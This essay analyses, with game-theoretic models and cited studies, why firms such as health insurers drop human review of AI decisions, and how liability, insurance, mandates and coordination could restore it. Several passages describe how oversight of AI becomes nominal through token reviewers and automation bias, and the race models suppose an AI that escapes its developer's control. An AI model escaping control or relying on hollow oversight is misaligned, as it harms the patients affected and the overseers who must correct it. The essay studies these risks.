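Companies may prefer the blame to fall on the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver could have braked, whereas a doctor who has one second to review each file can do almost nothing. *The Interposition Problem*, an essay on a European Commission forum, describes systems in which the user "technically authorises" but the AI effectively decides. It suggests looking for signs of this, such as how quickly people confirm and how much their approval rates vary between types of action.

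A company can also lower its liability charge by hiring a reviewer who absorbs blame. Suppose L is 2.5, but the insurer can hire a token reviewer for 0.3, and courts will then put 80% of the blame on that person. The insurer pays 0.3 for the reviewer and 0.5 for its remaining share of L. The total of 0.8 is less than the 1 it gains by undercutting a careful competitor. A liability rule that seemed strong enough would therefore lead the insurer to hire someone to sign off on decisions without reviewing them.

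Vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for the wrongs of its employees, closes much of this gap. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment on how mock jurors reassign fault from AI systems, sets out the case for treating the AI like an employee as well. The company using it would then pay the AI's entire share of the damages. This rule seems better for protecting review, since the company would gain nothing by shifting blame between its AI and its employees. It works less well if the reviewer is an outside contractor. The law also cannot simply penalize the AI, since Kolt (2026) doubts that conventional incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed.

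### Whether underwriters can police review

Companies insure themselves against liability, so much of the charge will reach them as a premium. Suppose an underwriter (a company that sells liability cover) expects to pay out 1 a year for a health insurer that keeps review and 3.5 for one that drops it. If the premium follows the risk, dropping review costs the health insurer 2.5. If the underwriter cannot tell the difference and charges everyone the same, dropping review costs the health insurer nothing. If the underwriter then made clients pay half of every claim, dropping review would cost the health insurer 1.25.

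An underwriter is in some ways a better inspector than a rival. It can demand access before it sells a policy, it does not compete for the client's patients, and it loses money if it believes a false report. It could plant wrongful refusals in the reviewers' queue and base the premium on how many they catch.

An insurer can price risk best for frequent, modest errors, because it soon learns from claims whether the premium was right. For rare disasters it may have no claims to learn from, and an underwriter that asks few questions can win clients for years before a large claim arrives. Many clients may also use the same AI model, so a single flaw could bring claims from all of them at once. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies.

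Lawmakers could require insurance, which would also help when the liable party is insolvent. *Delegation Rights* proposes that providers of high-risk AI agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. But compulsory insurance with a flat premium would compensate victims without changing the race.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

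Several provisions address the weaknesses that keep the charge low. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a victim may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It cannot exclude its liability by contract or reduce what it owes because a third party was also at fault. A software vendor should therefore have trouble shifting liability to a hospital doctor who missed the software's error.

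The directive does much less about a company that stops reviewing decisions, because liability falls mainly on whoever makes the software. A company that builds AI for its own use counts as a manufacturer, but one that buys an ordinary product and dismisses its reviewers generally does not. The directive also covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover an unreviewed refusal that left a patient with a large bill. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for AI agents that lose their users' money, and reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear such losses.

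Member states must also write the directive into national law, and many are late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

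A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more relevant to the delegation race. It would have made it easier to sue companies that used AI carelessly, as well as those that built it. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the existing AI Act was enough.

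In the United States, federal lawmakers have produced proposals:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable, under both civil and criminal law, for hacking by those agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).
- Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would lower the hurdles for outsiders who want to take AI developers to court (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
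- Senate negotiators drafted a duty of care for AI companies, in a bill that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

More may follow in January, when the Democrats take control of Congress. They are preparing bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Hawley's position is at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

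These proposals mostly address AI that breaks into computers or causes a catastrophe, and they focus mainly on the companies that develop it. A health insurer that quietly cut its reviewers' time from ten minutes to one minute would probably face little new liability under any of them. If the insurer stands to gain 1 from the cut, a law that raises the charge only for its software vendor would barely change its choice, unless the vendor makes human review a condition of sale.

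## Moving to the better of two equilibria

A delegation charge between 1 and 2 makes joint restraint an equilibrium, but it does not bring back review that the insurers have already dropped. Suppose the charge is 1.2 and neither insurer checks its AI's refusals, so each gets 0.8. An insurer that restored review alone would get 0. Neither will restore it unless it is confident enough that its rival will too, although each would get 4 if both did.

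### How much confidence restraint requires

Let p be the probability, in one insurer's judgement, that its rival will keep review. Keeping review then pays 4p on average, because the insurer gets 4 if the rival keeps review too and 0 if it does not. Dropping review pays

p(5 − L) + (1 − p)(2 − L) = 2 − L + 3p.

Keeping review is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 − L + 3p, which means

p ≥ 2 − L.

| Delegation charge (L) | Confidence in the rival that an insurer needs |
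|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 1.8 | 20% |
| 2.0 | None |

Raising the charge from 1.2 to 1.8 leaves both equilibria in place, but makes the better one much easier to reach.

In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared two such equilibria by multiplying the players' losses from abandoning each one alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. An insurer that abandons joint review falls from 4 to 5 − L and loses L − 1. An insurer that abandons joint delegation falls from 2 − L to 0 and loses 2 − L. Joint review is therefore risk dominant when (L − 1)² is greater than (2 − L)², which means L is above 1.5. At a charge of 1.5, an insurer needs exactly 50% confidence that the other will choose review, so the definition agrees with the simpler even-odds test for repeated games.

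### How small doubts can decide the outcome

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason to expect the risk-dominant equilibrium. They studied games in which each player is slightly unsure of the payoffs and has private information about them.

Suppose each insurer asks its own lawyers to estimate L. The estimates may be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and neither insurer sees the other's. An insurer with an estimate of 2 or more keeps review whatever it expects its rival to do. An insurer with an estimate of 1.95 keeps review if it is at least 5% confident that its rival will. It is, because there is a 28% chance that the rival's estimate is above 2, in which case the rival will certainly keep review. Insurers with slightly lower estimates now know that any rival with an estimate of 1.95 or above will keep review, so they keep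 it too, and the same reasoning extends to successively lower estimates.

A similar chain of reasoning starts from low estimates. An insurer with an estimate of 1 or less drops review whatever its rival does, so one with an estimate of 1.05 also drops it, and so on for higher estimates. The two chains meet at 1.5, where an insurer needs 50% confidence and thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own.

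If the true charge is 1.4 and the lawyers are never wrong by more than 0.05, both insurers know that joint review is an equilibrium, but both still drop review. A regulator that raises the charge only just above 1 may therefore achieve nothing, and 1.5 is a safer target. However, real boards are unlikely to reason through dozens of steps, and two insurers with a long habit of careful review might well continue it at a charge of 1.4.

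### Groups that depend on their least careful member

Sometimes a whole industry does only as well as its least careful member, as when one scandal turns the public against every insurer. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested people in this position in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991) describes the design in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each level of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each level of their own. After every round, they learned the lowest choice.

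If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30 a round. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Everyone choosing 7 was an equilibrium, and no other outcome was better for anybody. Yet the first choices varied widely, and within ten rounds 72% of the students were choosing 1, the lowest effort.

The belief threshold helps explain why. A student choosing between 7 and 1 needs to be 50% confident that everyone else will choose 7. With one partner, that means being 50% confident in the partner. In a group of 15 who choose independently, it means being about 95% confident in each of the other 14. Fixed pairs did coordinate on the best outcome, but students who got a new partner each round did not.

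Later experimenters found the same collapse in groups as small as six. Even so, *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of these experiments, concludes that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups do better when the best outcome pays much more than the others, when effort costs little, and when they have more rounds to experiment. They also seem to do better when they can raise their effort in small steps. Insurers could likewise restore review for a few per cent of refusals at a time, so that each loses little if its rival does not follow.

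### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a shared disaster can also keep a group cooperating, but only if its members know roughly what would cause the disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1, and every chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

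| What the students knew | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did no harm. Uncertainty about where it began destroyed cooperation.

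When the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have bought 15 chips each, a student's fifteenth chip costs €1 and saves them €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by at most 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also pays each student €0.05, so the buyer spends €1 to gain at most €0.20. The ten students together would gain up to €2 from that chip, so the uncertain threshold put them back in a prisoner's dilemma.

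When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When it was uncertain, students pledged slightly more, but around four-fifths of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

Cooperation can survive a little uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that it would succeed below a critical level of uncertainty and fail above it, and their later experiment strongly supported this. With the payoffs above, the critical level is a range of about 16 chips, where the expected benefit of contributing one more €1 chip equals its cost. Experiments cited in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that even a very uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold.

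Insurers may likewise suspect that enough wrongful refusals would provoke a crackdown on the whole industry. If they don't know how many it would take, each has reason to cut review a little further. Unlike with the climate, a regulator can choose this threshold. It could announce in advance the rate of wrongful refusals at which it would suspend automated refusals at every insurer, but this would work only if insurers believed the regulator would follow through.

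### Ways to build confidence

The simplest way to move players to the better equilibrium is to let them communicate. Devetag and Ortmann describe a 1992 game in which Russell Cooper and three colleagues gave paired players 1,000 points each if both took a risk. A player who took the risk alone earned nothing, and a player who played safe earned 800. A player needs to be 80% confident that the other will take the risk before taking it too, the same confidence an insurer needs when facing a charge of 1.2. Players usually failed to reach the better outcome without communication. They still failed often when only one player could send a message, but letting both send messages eliminated the failures.

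Insurers have more reason to lie than those players did. A player who meant to play safe got 800 whatever the other did, so had nothing to gain by lying. At a charge of 1.2, an insurer that means to drop review gets 3.8 if its rival keeps review and 0.8 if its rival drops it too. It would therefore like its rival to expect it to keep review, whatever it plans to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out this problem in 1990. Talk probably works best when the insurers can check some of what they hear.

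Public signals work differently, because each insurer knows that the other has seen them. If a regulator publishes an estimate of the charge that both insurers trust more than their own lawyers, neither has to guess what the other has read. Abraham and colleagues similarly think that states need common knowledge of the dangers as well as ways to verify restraint. It also helps if the signal points to one obvious rule. When the threshold was 150 chips and the group had ten members, 56% of the students bought exactly 15. "Ten minutes for every refusal" could be such a rule for insurers, and a law can make it the obvious one. But a newspaper report that a large insurer has dismissed its reviewers is also a public signal, and could move the whole industry toward the worse equilibrium.

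An insurer can also lead by promising unconditionally to keep review. This is a mistake in the original game, but it can work once the charge is above 1, because the rival's best reply is then to keep review too. At a charge of 1.2, the leader gives up 0.8 for every year it waits and gains 3.2 for every year after its rival follows, so it can come out ahead even after waiting a while. It must commit visibly and in a way that is hard to undo, such as by signing long contracts with its reviewers. It must also be right that its rival's charge is above 1, because a rival with a charge of only 0.9 will never follow.

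Starting small can help a large group coordinate. Roberto Weber showed this in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), using the same kind of game as van Huyck and colleagues. Groups that started large never coordinated well, but some that started as pairs and grew slowly did, provided newcomers knew the group's history. Two insurers that trust each other might therefore restore review first, then admit others one at a time.

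### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A threshold pledge binds its signatories only once a set number have signed. In the original game, anyone outside the pledge gained by staying out. A charge above 1 removes that gain, so the threshold can be lower.

Suppose there are ten insurers, and let s be the share of an insurer's nine rivals that keep review. If payoffs change linearly with s, keeping review yields 4s and dropping it yields 2 − L + 3s. An insurer does better by keeping review when s exceeds 2 − L, the same threshold as before.

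At a charge of 1.8, an insurer does better by keeping review if at least two of its nine rivals keep it, so a pledge can take effect with three signatures. Each of the other seven insurers then has three careful rivals and does better by joining them. At a charge of 1.2, an insurer needs eight careful rivals for review to be the better choice, so the pledge needs nine signatures. If it took effect with only five, each signatory would do better by breaking it, and the pledge would hold only if somebody enforced it. Requiring all ten signatures would let one reluctant insurer block the pledge even though nine are enough.

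The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg credit these restrictions with turning the problem into one of coordination, because a country that lost more from them than it gained by free-riding would want to join as long as others did.

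### Paying rivals to coordinate

An institution could reward insurers that keep review instead of penalizing those that drop it. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) compares the two approaches in a model where firms copy the strategies that earn the most. Before choosing a technology, pairs of firms can commit to coordinate. An institution spends a limited budget on encouraging firms to commit and on making them honour the commitment.

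Rewards mostly produced more coordination than punishments of the same cost. Their advantage was largest, at 31 percentage points, when the better technology was only slightly more profitable than the other. When it was far more profitable, punishments did better by up to about 7 points for many ways of dividing the institution's budget. The effect of rewards also depended less on how the budget was divided, at least when the two technologies were close in value.

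These results apply only loosely to human review. Firms in the model do best when they choose different technologies and the firm with the more profitable one compensates the other, whereas both insurers need to make the same choice. The model also assumes that a punishment costs the institution as much as it costs the firm. A reward of 1.2 and a charge of 1.2 give the insurers the same incentive, but if both insurers keep review, the reward costs 2.4 every year, while the charge can cost very little because nobody incurs it.

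A temporary reward would be cheaper. At a charge of 1.2, an extra payment of just over 0.8 for keeping review makes restraint dominant, and once both insurers have restored review, the payments could in theory stop. Van Huyck and colleagues similarly removed the cost of effort for a few rounds. By the fifth round, 96% of the students chose the highest effort. When the cost came back, 84% dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. The effect of a short subsidy might last longer with two insurers than with fifteen students, but a large industry would probably need something permanent.

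### Whether AI races are already stag hunts

If AI races are already stag hunts, rivals need assurance about one another more than they need penalties. Writers argued about this throughout 2026, though they were discussing the development of more powerful AI, not delegation to it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two people with the opposing view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement would be unstable, because either side could race ahead to a decisive advantage and would fear that the other was about to. Hunter Ash adds that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison, because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and then retaliate if attacked. Ash thinks building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with,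 and it loses if its rival secretly builds AGI and keeps control of it. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

The post replies with a model. The winner of the race gains W and the loser loses the same amount, but with probability q the winner loses control of its AI and both suffer a disaster of size D. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that breaks a pact and builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, so it does better by keeping the pact when

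q > W/(W + D).

Ash's figure of 50% is correct if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, the race becomes a stag hunt when q is above 10%. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

The harm from losing the race does not appear in this formula, which the post treats as an answer to Ash. That answers Ash only in part, because the harm from losing still affects how much a country must trust its rival. In the same model, the confidence needed is (1 − q)W/(qD). With D nine times W, that is 90% when q is 11%, 63% when q is 15% and 44% when q is 20%. If losing were twice as bad as winning is good, the 63% would rise to 72%. So Ash is wrong that an agreement needs such a high risk of catastrophe, but right that the fear of losing makes one harder to reach. Secret projects would destroy the trust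 an agreement needs.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) asks when two players should let AI systems design their own successors. A player who does so gains 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players. Conitzer analyzes two extremes, in which the second player to do so either doubles the damage or adds nothing to it, and suspects that the truth lies between them. The middle row of the table extends the same payoffs to a case halfway between the two.

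| Damage added by a second racer | Both gain from racing | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | r below 0.5 | r from 0.5 to 1 | Never | r above 1 |
| Half as much | r below 0.67 | r from 0.67 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
| None | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never |

Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well do the same, since the house will burn down anyway if the materials are bad. It seems absurd for both to light candles, but they might if they had always lit tiny ones and the shops now sold only large ones. AI companies may similarly expect one another to race because racing used to be fairly safe.

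Other models also differ on when restraint is possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and keeping pace with safety research can both be equilibria at intermediate risk. Faster safety research favours restraint, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. The possibility of sudden new weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse, and only the accumulation of existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

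Some critics of racing make broader arguments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also doubts that going fast is clearly good for the racer. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call the competition between the United States and China a stag hunt because one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it. This shows that both can gain from cooperating, but a stag hunt also requires that each would do worse by breaking an agreement, which their argument does not show.

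Much of the dispute depends on a few facts about payoffs: how likely a lone racer is to cause a disaster that it suffers too, how bad that would be compared with losing the race, and how much danger a second racer adds. The players act on their own estimates of these payoffs. If one government thinks the risk is 2% and the other thinks it is 20%, the first may race whatever the other does, and the second then does better by racing too.

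How far ahead the players look also matters. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, two players who always made unsafe moves earned more in each round than two who always made safe ones. Over the whole race, the safe pair could expect 59 points each. The unsafe pair could expect 61 each if the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60%. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's results may therefore see no dilemma even when the company's owners see a serious one.

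Whether a delegation race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much business a company gains by dropping review while its rivals keep it, and on how much of the resulting damage it bears itself. A health insurer's wrongful refusals mainly harm patients, so unless the insurer is charged for them, its race is probably still a prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory that lets AI approve changes to its own security systems is closer to the neighbour with the candles, since a serious failure could ruin that laboratory as well as its rivals.

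## Laws that require human review

A law that requires human review penalises insurers that drop the review, as liability and taxes can. It also gives each insurer a reason to expect that its rival will keep human review.

Suppose that each year a regulator catches 30% of the insurers that drop review and fines each one 4. The expected fine is then 1.2, and an insurer needs to be 80% confident that its rival will keep review in order to keep review itself. A law that binds both insurers, with inspections that both can see, might give them that confidence where a private promise might not. If the expected fine were below 1, the law would still fail, however well the insurers knew it.

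### Why rivals ask for a rule

The economist Thomas Schelling described how people can want a rule that none of them would follow alone. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) starts with the reaction to a brain injury that the Boston player Teddy Green suffered from an opponent's stick. Hockey players still went without helmets because of vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets would put them at a disadvantage. One told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, but that the other players didn't wear them either. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he said. Another, shaken by Green's injury, said he would start wearing a helmet but kept playing without one. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

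The two insurers are in the same position. Each should vote for any enforced rule that costs it less than the 2 it gains from joint review, but would drop review as soon as enforcement stopped. So an insurer that lobbies for a mandate while cutting its own reviewers may sincerely want the mandate.

Schelling distinguishes choices that people will keep making once they expect others to do the same from choices that always need enforcement. A helmet rule could become unnecessary after one season if players avoid helmets only because they fear ridicule, but the league will always need referees to enforce it if playing without a helmet helps a player win. Requiring a choice can also change what it signals. Nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. Similarly, investors might think an insurer is badly run if it alone pays for thorough review,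 but not if the law requires it.

A rule can be worth having even if it doesn't cover some rivals. Schelling looks for the smallest group whose members do better by restraining themselves than they would if nobody did. Suppose there are ten insurers, and payoffs change evenly with the number that keep human review. The smallest such group is six. Each member gets about 2.2, slightly more than the 2 it would get if nobody kept review, while each of the four outsiders gets 4. The six would support a law that covered only them, though they would resent the outsiders.

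Existing companies can also use a mandate to keep new ones out. Suppose a review law costs every insurer 0.5 a year, whatever its size. The two large insurers' payoffs each rise from 2 to 3.5. An entrant a tenth of their size would earn 0.4 without the cost but lose 0.1 with it, so it stays out. If the cost were proportional to size, the entrant would pay 0.05 and could compete. Reviewers' pay mostly grows with the number of decisions, but the costs of certification, audits and legal advice do not, so the large insurers might favour more paperwork than review needs. Schelling notes that people who want to organise a collective choice may be conspirators setting up a monopoly.

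When the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, it exempted players who had already turned professional. This did newcomers little harm because most players already wore helmets. But a law requiring human review could give established insurers a lasting cost advantage if it exempted software already in use.

### What the laws demand

The main European rules and three American state laws on health insurance differ in what they ask of the reviewer.

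| Law | Who must review | What the reviewer can do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A person at the organisation that makes the decision | Reconsider it after hearing the individual's objections | National data protection authorities, which can fine up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, with Article 26 | Trained and competent people chosen by the organisation using a high-risk system | Disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Usually the developer before sale, then national market surveillance authorities |
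| California's SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issue | Decide whether care is medically necessary | State health plan and insurance regulators, which can inspect the AI tools |
| Texas's SB 815 | A human reviewer, because automated systems may not make refusals even partly | Make the refusal | The state insurance commissioner, who can audit the use of AI at any time |
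| Arizona's HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Use independent medical judgement before a refusal | The state insurance department |

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to face important decisions "based solely on automated processing". It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, so review may happen only after someone has been refused and asks for it.

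Companies may try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who does nothing. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidelines that require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to use the contract exception, even where a person could have made the decision.

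Article 14 is more detailed about the reviewer's powers, but the EU has postponed it until December 2027 for the uses listed as high-risk. It requires developers to build systems that people can oversee effectively. Nobody has to confirm each output, except for some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, so a company might comply by having one well-trained supervisor oversee thousands of decisions. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but not claims handling.

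The state laws fit the two insurers better because they cover individual refusals. California's took effect in January 2025, Texas's in September 2025 and Arizona's in July 2026. All three require people to decide every medical refusal, but none sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An insurer can therefore still undercut a careful rival by rushing its own doctors. A federal law overriding state AI rules, such as the one Senate negotiators have drafted, could also put the three laws in doubt, depending on its wording.

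### Whether required review is real

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green studied 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, and that the policies make it easier to justify using faulty algorithms. Officials can point to the human overseer, who then takes the blame for the algorithm's mistakes. Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the form of oversight they plan.

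Experiments with doctors support Green's first point. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

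Training may not solve this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and advice from a language model to 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI. Physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73%, while those with sound advice averaged 85%. Under Article 14, overseers are supposed to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI, and these physicians were better prepared for that than most. But both experiments used far more errors than a good AI would make, and the participants knew they were being studied, so neither shows how much an insurer's doctors would miss in ordinary work.

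Reviewers are probably more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching simulated baggage scans for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Bastani and Cachon (2025), in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, explain why paying reviewers to stay attentive gets more expensive as AI improves. An employer cannot see attention, so it has to pay for results, and most results are good whether or not the reviewer was attentive, because the AI was right.

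Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewing a file attentively costs a reviewer $1 of effort, and that attentive reviewers catch 60% of errors while inattentive ones catch none. The insurer pays a reward for each file that contains no uncaught error. If the AI errs in 5% of files, attention raises the chance of earning the reward by 5% × 60% = 3 percentage points, so the reward must be at least $1/0.03, or about $33 per file, to make attention worthwhile. If the AI errs in 0.5% of files, the reward must be about $333. The insurer then pays ten times as much per file while reviewers catch a tenth as many errors, so the cost of each error caught rises a hundredfold, from about $1,100 to about $110,000.

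The insurer could instead fine reviewers for errors they miss, but few employees would accept fines large enough to work. It could also pay them for each refusal they overturn, but then they would overturn sound refusals too.

Planted errors avoid much of this problem because the insurer knows the right answer in advance. If it plants errors in 5% of files and pays slightly more than $33 for each one caught, the reviewer has enough incentive to read carefully. The insurer pays that bonus on only 3% of files, so it spends about $1 per file however rare real errors become. It must also dock the reviewer's pay for overturning sound refusals. A law could require a minimum catch rate, measured by an outside auditor, instead of a signature.

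A cap on workload is cruder but easier to enforce. American rules limit technicians who examine Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, which allows an average of almost five minutes a slide. Laboratories must also have a second person re-examine at least 10% of the cases judged negative. If an insurer's doctors were each limited to six refusals an hour, the insurer would have to pay for ten minutes of a doctor's time per refusal. The limit would not make the doctors concentrate, but the insurer would gain much less by rushing them.

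Reviewing only selected cases would save more. Suppose a filter selects a fifth of the refusals, and these contain four-fifths of the errors. The error rate in those files is 20%, so the reward needed for attention falls from $33 to about $8 a file, and the insurer pays it on a fifth as many files. The other fifth of the errors would go out unreviewed unless random checks caught them. An insurer could also adjust the filter to send its reviewers less work, so the regulator would need to test the filter as well as the reviewers. California's law rules out this approach for medical refusals because a clinician has to decide every one.

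### Removing the reward for speed

A law can also make rushing less profitable instead of requiring care. The best-developed proposal of this kind is for stock trading, although the race there is to trade faster rather than to remove reviewers.

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. If news changes the value of a share, the first trader to react can buy at the old price from somebody who has not yet updated their offer. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price moved in one city, the typical opportunity to profit in the other lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Traders' heavy spending on faster connections affected who made the profit, but the profit per opportunity barely changed.

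Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then fills them all at once at a single price. The order of arrival within the interval does not matter. A trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster than a rival benefits only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, or one time in a thousand. Traders who react to the same news have to compete by offering a better price.

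*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders, which show who lost each race. It found about one race a minute for each large British company's shares. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of trading volume. Each race is worth a tiny amount, but the paper estimates that together such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

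Stock exchanges have had little reason to end speed races between traders. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, show that exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, so the market may not adopt a better design unless a regulator pushes for it.

A comparable rule for the insurers would hold every refusal until the third day after the request but let approvals go out at once. An insurer that skipped review could no longer answer sooner than one that used the three days to check, though it would still save on salaries. If speed accounted for half of each gain from dropping review, the rule would reduce the two gains from 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 1. A delegation charge just above 1 would then make restraint dominant, whereas the original game needs a charge above 2. No regulator could impose such a delay on opposing armies in a battle.

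### A waiting period for AI research

AI laboratories have recently asked for a rule that would slow them all. Within nine hours on one Saturday in September 2026, the four largest endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). They later signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But by the start of December there were no new laws and no real enforcement (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

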